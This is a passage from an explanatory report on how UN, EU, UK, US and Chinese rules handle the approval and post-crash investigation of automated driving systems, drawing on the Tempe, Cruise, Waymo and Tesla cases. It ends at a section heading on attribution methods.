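The UN's vehicle forum (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes both as taking the same approach, which centres on a safety case that the relevant authority reviews.

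R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the treaty's parties of the regulation on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It will not bind a party that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of about one month between the June vote and entry into force, which does not match this procedure.

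GTR 26 needed only the forum's vote, but it does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each party is expected to start a process for bringing all or part of the text into national law. A party that cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

### What R185 requires in a safety case

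R185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the two texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Auditors examine the safety management system, which is the set of processes the company uses to control risk throughout the life of the ADS. The ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

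The most detailed duties concern testing. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several by paragraph. Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) requires the safety case to contain test plans that explain how the manufacturer chose its scenarios, along with the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 requires assessors to check that simulation, track tests and road tests together give enough coverage to support the safety case. Paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) requires the evidence to provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the edges of the ODD. The manufacturer must also describe how it identifies and generates scenarios. Foretellix numbers this provision 5.3.2.13, which looks like the numbering of GTR 26.

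So the explanation R185 requires is about the choice of tests. The paragraphs Foretellix quotes list road testing as one of three sources of evidence and require the manufacturer to show what the testing covered. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes further than these paragraphs when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence.

A coverage figure depends on how the manufacturer divides up the possible scenes. Suppose the developer of the late-braking car sorts its crossing tests by four car speeds, five distances, three kinds of obstruction and two kinds of daylight. That makes 120 combinations, and if the tests include all of them, coverage is 100%. But every pedestrian in those tests was walking, so if the developer adds "walking or standing" as a fifth feature, the same tests cover half of 240 combinations. An assessor who knows that the policy relies on movement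 would insist on that feature. The rules do not require the developer to find out what the policy relies on, so the assessor may have to think of the feature without that information.

Assessors will also have to deal with gaps in R185. In a paper for the drafting group's October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK identified requirements with no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It asked whether the assessment section should be kept as it is, simplified or removed.

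A guidance document is meant to help, but WP.29 will not consider adopting it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). By then, R185 may have been in force for about two months. The guidance also cannot add missing duties, because a draft summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* supports the requirements "without introducing new obligations". One proposed passage would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. This could help with the crossing, because the developer would have to defend its choice of 3 m/s² as the hardest acceptable braking for a visible pedestrian. It still would not have to explain why the car missed that target.

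### Monitoring without reasons

Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers must monitor and report on their performance. This monitoring can detect late braking without showing its cause. The European Commission told the October meeting about safety performance indicators, including time-to-collision, which is the time left before impact if nothing changes. In the example, the time-to-collision is 2 seconds at 24 m, where the car should have started braking, and 0.8 seconds at 10 m, where it did.

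The Commission's researchers tested such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time-to-collision distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.832, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. The distance to the vehicle in front did slightly better, at 0.883. An indicator like this could flag the event at the crossing for investigation.

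NHTSA's outline of GTR 26 has six headings, from driving performance to monitoring after release, and none of them is about explaining individual decisions. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary of R185 by the law firm Shoosmiths, also focuses on performance and safety management. One proposal before the drafting group would require the car to explain an individual event. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, want the car to tell its user promptly when it abandons a handover of control, and why. The cause would usually be easy to state, such as the user not taking the controls in time. The proposal would not require the car to explain why it braked or steered.

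The forum has been cautious about AI. The session record on GlobalAutoRegs shows that in 2023 an expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, to consider a general ban on features that learn while the vehicle is in use. If a driving policy keeps learning after approval, the authority's evidence gradually stops describing the car on the road. The draft of GTR 26 included a statement on the use of AI, and in December 2025 the associations of vehicle makers and suppliers submitted a paper to clarify it (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025)). The work list for the next phase includes "software parameter adaptation" and system updates, so the forum still has work to do on systems that change after approval.

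### The second phase of the UN work

End-to-end systems are also on that work list, and in October 2026 Japan proposed a way to deal with them. According to its paper, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, since they depend less on detailed maps. The paper also lists three concerns: outsiders can see little of how the system reaches a decision, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash.

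Poor reproducibility would make the event at the crossing harder to analyse. If the car brakes at 10 m in one rerun and at 20 m in the next, an analyst cannot tell whether removing the van made a difference without doing many reruns to measure how much the result varies by itself.

Japan wants the group to identify and then discuss the issues, including possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, before considering amendments. It does not yet propose a rule. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the mandate for the second phase provides for intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The group decides by consensus, so a few determined countries could delay a new duty further. In the meantime, authorities will have to assess end-to-end cars under R185 as it stands.

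The Netherlands proposed a different approach to the forum's AI group in the same month. Its proposed AI management system would regulate how manufacturers handle data, develop and check models, control changes and monitor the results. The system would build on existing standards such as ISO 26262 and avoid both test procedures specific to AI products and the need to reapprove each model update.

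A process rule like this would help in the crossing case if nobody had checked whether the simulator included standing pedestrians, because an auditor could ask who approved the training scenes and why. It would help less if the company had followed every procedure and the policy had still learned to rely on movement. The plan to avoid renewed approval is most open to objection, because an authority that does not review an update depends entirely on the manufacturer's comparison of the old and new versions.

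The AI group is also writing a reference document, due as a formal paper at WP.29's June 2027 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) describes an early draft that covers what AI is, how the car industry uses it, its benefits and risks, and emerging practices for managing them. The document could give authorities a common vocabulary for questioning manufacturers, but it is not a regulation and will not require manufacturers to answer.

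Another October paper, from the UK, discusses letting a supplier obtain approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle that will carry it, which the drafting group may allow. Authorities would not have to assess the same system repeatedly, but the paper warns that information might be withheld and that legal responsibility might become unclear. If the supplier of the late-braking system did not share the reward function, the car's manufacturer could not explain the coasting.

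### The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March 2026. According to Recital 5 of the 2022 text, the rules have to include a safety management system, parameters for the traffic scenarios, and criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the "relevant traffic scenarios, hazard and risks". They must also include criteria for judging the validation results, particularly those from simulation, and a list of the data that manufacturers report from cars in use. In the 2022 text, Part 2 of Annex III covers the safety concept and the audit, and Part 5 covers reporting.

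EU rules therefore give manufacturers clear duties to document and to justify. Under the regulation, authorities assess an opaque policy from the outside, by examining the hazards the manufacturer considered, the company's processes and the car's behaviour in tests. They can refuse approval if the safety concept ignores, for example, people standing beside parked vans. But recital 5 does not imply that the manufacturer must make a learned policy readable.

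Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) list opacity and unpredictability among the ways AI differs from traditional vehicle systems. Documentation of a hand-written rule usually includes the reason for a decision, but an accurate description of a learned policy may not. Under the same legal duty to document, the authority therefore gets less information than it used to.

### How far the AI Act reaches cars

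Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, looks relevant. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that a 2026 amendment moved the start of the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

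The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars. The vehicle type-approval laws are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under Article 2(2), as adopted in 2024, "only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply" to high-risk systems in Section B products, apart from a limited provision on regulatory sandboxes. Articles 107 and 109 amend the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components.

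The AI Act can therefore affect cars in the future, through vehicle rules that the Commission has yet to write. The requirements that the Commission has to take into account include data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping, as well as Article 13. The phrase "taking into account" leaves it a good deal of freedom, and it could decide that existing audits and safety cases already do enough. Even if it copied Article 13 faithfully, the information would go to the deployer, so it would help the company that runs a robotaxi fleet rather than the pedestrian. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the European framework "relatively patchwork", with national laws still differing alongside the UN and EU rules.

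### Why the rights to explanation may not cover a braking decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, where a deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The annex covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not driving a car. Point 2 of the annex includes safety components for managing and operating road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that point. Even if driving were listed, a pedestrian could not use Article 86 against the maker of an approved car, because it is not among the articles that Article 2(2) applies to Section B products.

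Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision, a dispute that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces back to 2017.

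The EU's Court of Justice clarified what the right requires in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough.

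A pedestrian would have difficulty getting the same kind of account from the maker of the late-braking car. The right depends on personal data, and the car may have treated the pedestrian only as a moving or standing shape, though camera footage that allows someone to identify the person would probably count as personal data. The car was also deciding its own speed, not assessing the pedestrian as an individual the way a credit score assesses a customer. If the car stops 2 m past the line without touching anyone, it is also hard to show that the decision significantly affected the pedestrian.

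The argument is stronger if the car hits the pedestrian, because a serious injury is a significant effect and Article 22 does not limit such effects to formal rulings such as refusing a loan. A court could still find that the injury came from a physical event and not from a decision "concerning" the person under data protection law. Article 15 may be more useful for obtaining a copy of any footage of the pedestrian that the company still holds, which would show what happened but not why the car acted as it did.

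### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broad standard for authorising self-driving cars. Under section 1, a car must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally", and under section 2 the government must write safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government is to set out the detailed process in secondary legislation and publish guidance on what makes a safety case sufficient, so it could still ask for evidence of why a driving policy acts as it does without amending the Act. Section 24 makes it an offence for a regulated company to give false information relevant to vehicle safety or to withhold such information. A company that knew why its cars were braking late and hid the cause from an authority that asked could be committing a crime, but the offence does not require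 a company to discover a cause it does not know.

In the United States, NHTSA sets the federal safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. No federal authority approves the ADS before sale. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that the country has no unified federal framework for certifying an ADS and that the standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. NHTSA can investigate suspected defects and demand information, so it tends to ask why a vehicle made a manoeuvre only after something has gone wrong.

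NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026, and the suggested chapters include safety cases, validation and post-crash behaviour. GTR 26 could lead to binding federal duties, but NHTSA would first have to take them through US rule-making. In January 2026 it asked the public whether the draft conflicted with existing US standards and how it might affect innovation.

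States regulate the use of automated vehicles on their roads. California requires permits for testing and for commercial deployment. An applicant for deployment has to describe the operational design domain (ODD), summarise its testing and certify, based on its tests, that it considers the vehicles safe for public roads.

California's testing rules have also included something close to a duty to explain single events. Under section 227.50, as it stood before a revision that the state proposed in 2025, companies had to describe the causes of disengagements in plain language that a non-technical reader could follow. A disengagement occurs when the system or the test driver ends automated driving because of a failure or for safety. In practice, companies could satisfy the rule with stock phrases, such as "perception discrepancy" in Waymo's early reports. That phrase would narrow down the cause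 of late braking at the crossing, but an assessor could not use it to predict which pedestrians the car was likely to misjudge next.

China is basing its national regulation on the draft GTR 26. At GRVA's January 2026 session, China's representative said that the national text would have additional and more detailed provisions to fit the country's regulatory system. China could therefore introduce more specific duties than the UN, and do so sooner, because it can change its own rules without consensus among the parties.

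### Explainable systems or technology-neutral rules

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, has called for explainable AI in automated vehicles. The makers of the UN rules have instead favoured technology neutrality. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) describes the framework as "strictly technology-neutral". CLEPA represents car suppliers and helped to draft the rules, so it has an interest in keeping every design open to its members. The mandate for the second phase also requires proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral.

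There are good reasons for neutrality. A law that banned opaque networks might keep a safer car off the road in favour of a more dangerous one whose network is easier to interpret. A law that prescribed a particular explanation method could become outdated within a few years. Manufacturers might also meet a general demand for explanations with ones that sounded plausible, whether or not they were accurate.

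But under technology-neutral rules, an authority can still learn more about some designs than others. It can read a modular system's object list, but for an end-to-end system it may have to rely on tests alone. The Forum's position is most persuasive here, because authorities have to judge how the car will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

Legislators could address much of this concern without favouring a design. R185could require every manufacturer to show, for any serious fault, that it understands the cause well enough to predict when the fault will recur, and to confirm the prediction with new tests. For the late-braking car, the manufacturer might predict that the car will brake late for standing pedestrians but not for walking ones. The same duty would apply to hand-written rules and learned policies. Compliance would probably cost more for an end-to-end system. Manufacturers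 might call this unfair, but part of the extra cost comes from a difference in how well they understand their products.

### Disclosure to an authority and disclosure to the public

Even a full explanation may never reach the public, as the dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, shows. It is a driver assistance system, so R185 does not cover it, but a European authority still has to approve it. Tesla relied on Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not fit existing rules. The applicant has to state why the technology is incompatible with those rules, describe its safety implications, and provide test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety. A national authority can then grant provisional approval for its own territory while the EU decides.

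The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in April 2026 and has since argued for its adoption across the EU, but the safety data behind the approval are not public. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, attribute this to pressure from Tesla. Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go Public* (2026) reports that the company asked the Dutch to promise never to release the data.

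*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) calls this part of a wider pressure campaign. The pressure does not show that the Dutch review was inadequate, but while the evidence remains secret, outsiders cannot determine whether it was or how much the RDW got to examine.

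Outside researchers have been able to examine some of Tesla's figures because the company had published them. According to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026), Tesla also presented these figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, and researchers consider them misleading. Officials may have noticed the same weaknesses on their own, but publication let people with no stake in the approval check the claims. Nobody outside government can do that with the confidential test results.

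Confidentiality is partly justified, because test files can reveal trade secrets and companies may report near misses more openly if competitors and journalists will not see the reports. But Europe restricts access heavily. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* notes that other national authorities can see the information manufacturers supply, while independent researchers, civil society groups and the public cannot, even when it concerns system failures and near-collisions. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote on EU-wide approval as early as 15 December 2026.

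An authority could publish much of a safety case without exposing the software. For the late-braking car, it could publish a list of the tested scenes without revealing the network's weights or the training method. A road safety group could then see that every pedestrian in the 1,000 tests was walking, and ask what the car does when someone stands still.

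## Reconstructing a decision after a crash

Approval covers a type of vehicle, but a crash investigator has to explain a single event. Starting from the collision, the investigator secures the records, establishes whether the ADS was driving, recovers what it perceived, recovers or re-runs its decision, and tests what would have changed the outcome. Legally required recorders help with the first two steps and part of the third. The rest depends on data that usually only the manufacturer has.

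### What the recorders in the car store

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of data from around the time of a crash, such as speed, braking, steering and seat-belt use. US rules long set the pre-crash recording period at 5 seconds, and a December 2024 amendment extends it to 20 seconds for future cars. Regulators designed the EDR with human drivers in mind, so it records what the car did but not what its software perceived.

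A DSSAD adds information about the ADS. The version already in force, for Level 3 lane-keeping systems under UN Regulation No. 157, logs time-stamped events such as activation, handover requests and emergency manoeuvres. It records the type of cause for a handover, such as a system failure, but no cause for an ordinary braking decision.

The DSSAD under R185 and GTR 26 will also hold time-series data on the vehicle's motion and sensor information around events such as collisions, according to the *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible group agreed in April 2026 to require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The late-braking car takes about 2.9 seconds to travel the last 30 m to the stop line, so the images would cover the whole approach.

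They would do so only if something triggered the recording. A typical EDR trigger is a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and braking at 6 m/s² changes the speed by only 3.2 km/h in that time. If the car stops 2 m past the line without touching anyone, it may store no time series. Choosing a more sensitive trigger is difficult. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the vehicle makers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, warns that on lorries and buses a sudden-deceleration trigger is too sensitive for storing such data over several months.

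The data also have to survive the crash. UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), the notes of a February meeting, lists fire-resistant storage as unresolved, and in November the Netherlands proposed further work on it (the paper is on GlobalAutoRegs). The draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers store DSSAD data on or off the vehicle, as long as investigators can retrieve them through an interface that follows a public standard. Manufacturers must also supply the information needed to interpret the data, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

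These records are useful for establishing who was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that the times at which control passed between system and human help to determine who was responsible. An investigator needs the history of these handovers as well as the status at impact, because people often grab the wheel at the last moment.

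Neither recorder's data is enough by itself to explain why the car coasted. If the DSSAD shows that the car detected the pedestrian at 30 m, that rules out late detection, but the cause could still be a badly chosen reward, misleading training data or a wrongly coded traffic rule.

### The record the crossing would need

To choose between those causes, an investigator would need much more of what passed through the car's computer.

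| Record | What it would settle at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor input, with time stamps | What the software received, and from what distance it could have detected the pedestrian |
| Software build, model weights, settings and map version | Which policy made the decision |
| The model's internal memory at 30 m | What it carried over from earlier moments |
| Intermediate outputs, such as objects, predictions and embeddings | Whether the system detected the person, and what it expected the person to do |
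| Candidate manoeuvres with their scores | Whether the system considered gentle braking, and how it rated it |
| Interventions by a checking layer | Which component finally braked |
| Random seeds and message timing | Whether a re-run can match the original |
| Brake commands and measured braking | Whether the brakes responded on time |

The scores would be especially useful. With the earlier made-up figures, a log entry at 30 m might show −3.0 for slowing gently and −2.4 for coasting, which means the system considered braking and rejected it. If the log also contains the predicted chance that the pedestrian steps out, the investigator can use it to narrow down the cause. The true chance at this crossing is one in ten, so if the system predicted that, the investigator would suspect the reward or the discount factor. If it predicted one in fifty, they would suspect the training data.

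Many learned policies output one trajectory without scoring any alternatives, so they would leave no record of how alternatives scored. Some newer models generate a written reason as they drive, but that text needs checking like any other explanation.

### How exactly a decision can be re-run

A trained network with fixed weights only does arithmetic, so it should produce the same output when given the same input, memory and random numbers on the same hardware. In practice, outputs can differ slightly between runs. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and a graphics processor may use a different order each time. Messages between components can also arrive a few milliseconds earlier or later. These differences matter mostly when two manoeuvres score almost the same.

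Deliberate randomness is easier to deal with, since a saved seed reproduces it. It is also unlikely to explain the late braking. The car coasted for 1.7 seconds, during which it made about 17 decisions. If the policy had a 30% chance of choosing to coast at each step, and the draws were independent, the chance of coasting every time would be 0.3¹⁷, or about one in a billion.

With a modular system, an analyst can test the planner without the cameras by feeding it the recorded object list. If the pedestrian is correctly on the list and the planner still coasts, the fault lies after perception. In a hybrid system, this works only if the company also saved the embeddings that the planner received.

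Re-running an end-to-end model's decision requires the full sensor input and the model's memory from the preceding seconds. Ordinary compressed video may not be enough, because compression alters the pixels. If the company has kept all this data, an exact re-run is as feasible as with a modular system, but it only reproduces the trajectory. To explain the trajectory, the analyst then has to change the input and see how the model's output changes.

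After such a change, the recording is usable only until the car in the re-run behaves differently from the real one. If it brakes earlier, its cameras are in a different place and the pedestrian might react differently, so a simulator has to generate the camera images and the pedestrian's movements from then on. Results may vary between runs, but if the car braked late in 90 of 100 re-runs with the van and 15 of 100 without it, that would still be strong evidence that the van contributed to the late braking.

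### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's test software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel had been looking down for most of the 6 seconds before the crash. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, could reconstruct how the software had classified the woman and the path it had predicted for her, because the modular system had logged both.

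| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Nothing, at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | Nothing in response to her |
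| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Nothing in response to her |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing in response to her |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car did slow slightly in the last seconds, but for a right turn it had already planned.

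The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its previous positions. So although sensors tracked the woman across the road for more than 5 seconds, the software kept restarting its prediction as if she were a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

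A second design choice then delayed the braking. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard merely to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision, which switched the ADS off, so a recorder that stored only the status at impact would have shown that a human was driving.

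The speeds in the NTSB's timeline allow a rough comparison of the two faults. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away, and braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped it in about 42 m. At 1.2 seconds, it was only about 22 m away, and the same braking would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The one second of suppressed braking therefore mattered less than the failure to predict her path.

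Uber also re-ran the sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company found that this version would have recognised the pedestrian about 88 m away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the time of impact. This is evidence that the new software could handle this scene. But it kept the tracking history, dropped the one-second delay, let braking build up faster and included other changes, so the re-run doesn't show which change made the difference. Restoring only the tracking history in the old software would have tested the effect of that change directly.

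Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, so Volvo also simulated the crash with that system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

The NTSB relied on data and a playback that Uber supplied to establish what the software had perceived. Volvo's standard modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data, which confirmed Uber's figures for the car's motion but included nothing about the classifications. The video was a poor substitute because the woman becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before impact, whereas radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour also found that people could see much better there than the video suggests.

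If the car had used an end-to-end model, the investigators might have had only the images and the car's path. Even the timeline they did have does not show why the perception software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

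Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the data for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact. The software therefore pulled the car out of the traffic lane, when the car should have stayed where it was. The woman's legs had remained in view of one camera, but the system did not keep track of her. An investigator who examined only the planner would have found it working as designed, because pulling over was its intended response to a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

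Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings that day, it tried to show officials the full video but had connection problems, and it did not tell them about the dragging. Its first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. The evidence existed throughout, but the authorities depended on Cruise to point out the dragging.

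### US incident reports

Cruise had to file those reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash must still be reported after a last-second takeover like the one in Tempe. Companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. The most serious reports used to be due within one day, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often did not follow up for several days.

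The reports contain "basic information" that helps the agency decide which crashes to pursue, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The notice estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare, including one hour of an engineer's time, which would leave little time to re-run a decision. When companies learn something new, they must update nine fields, including the damage, the car's movement before the crash and what data are available. None of these fields specifically covers what the system perceived or why it acted.

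A company can give reasons in the narrative field, but it can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the narrative, the system's version name and whether the car was inside its ODD. According to NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions*, the form gained separate fields for hardware and software versions in 2023, though the 2025 revision shortened the form. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the programme's survival but criticised the agency for narrowing it and doing little about underreporting. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years.

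The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so the late-braking car's operator would have nothing to report if there was no impact. The International Transport Forum suggests that data on near misses may also be relevant, and wants incident reports to include information about the system's capabilities.

### A child hit in Santa Monica, 2026

In January 2026, in a crash resembling the event at the crossing, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo, whose driving software relies heavily on learned models, said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model of an attentive human driver, a person would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

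These figures concern the braking after the child appeared. NHTSA opened an investigation that also covered whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school and the time of day. To answer that by examining the driving policy, investigators would need to know how it represented the parked cars and the children nearby, and whether it had evaluated driving more slowly. Waymo's public figures are not enough to determine this.

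### Liability under the new EU directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cars placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defect, even if negligence is not proven. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

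Suppose the late-braking car hits and injures the pedestrian. Under Article 9, once the pedestrian has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than just handing over network weights, if this is possible at reasonable cost.

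If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the car did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If a manufacturer discloses everything and still cannot explain the coasting, the car is not automatically defective. But the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and would face excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The pedestrian could point out that the car detected someone at 30 m and did not brake until 10 m, which makes a defect likely without an explanation of how the network works.

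The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and an explanation can help it do so. By re-running the scene, it might show that the sensors could not have detected the pedestrian from more than 10 m away, although the court could then ask whether the sensors were good enough. Keeping few logs is a risky defence. A company cannot disclose data it never recorded, but it would also have little evidence to rebut the presumption. Courts in different countries will probably differ on how much new analysis they can demand until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it. According to the preamble, defendants are expected to compile and classify evidence they already have, which is less than running new experiments.

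### A US verdict and the missing crash data

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had run through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. The driver had a foot on the accelerator while reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

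The car had sent its crash data to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find them. Their expert then recovered data from the car's own computer, and their lawyers used the data to argue that the software had detected the obstacle ahead but neither braked nor warned the driver in time. Tesla blamed the driver and said it had mishandled the data by mistake rather than hidden them.

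Jurors do not publish their reasoning, so nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the verdict. Much like the pedestrian under the EU directive, the plaintiffs could argue from what the system had registered and what it then failed to do, without having to explain how the network worked. But they had to find the evidence themselves, whereas a European court could have presumed a defect if Tesla had failed to disclose that evidence.

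## Showing which parts of the scene a policy responded to

A log may show that the car detected a pedestrian at 30 m, but not whether the pedestrian affected the braking. Attribution methods are meant to measure that effect. They give each part of the input, such as a pixel, an object or a speed reading, a score for how much it contributed to the output, and usually display the scores as a heat map over the camera image. The scores mean different things under different methods, and nobody can tell just by looking at a map whether it accurately shows what influenced the output.

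### Four ways to score the input

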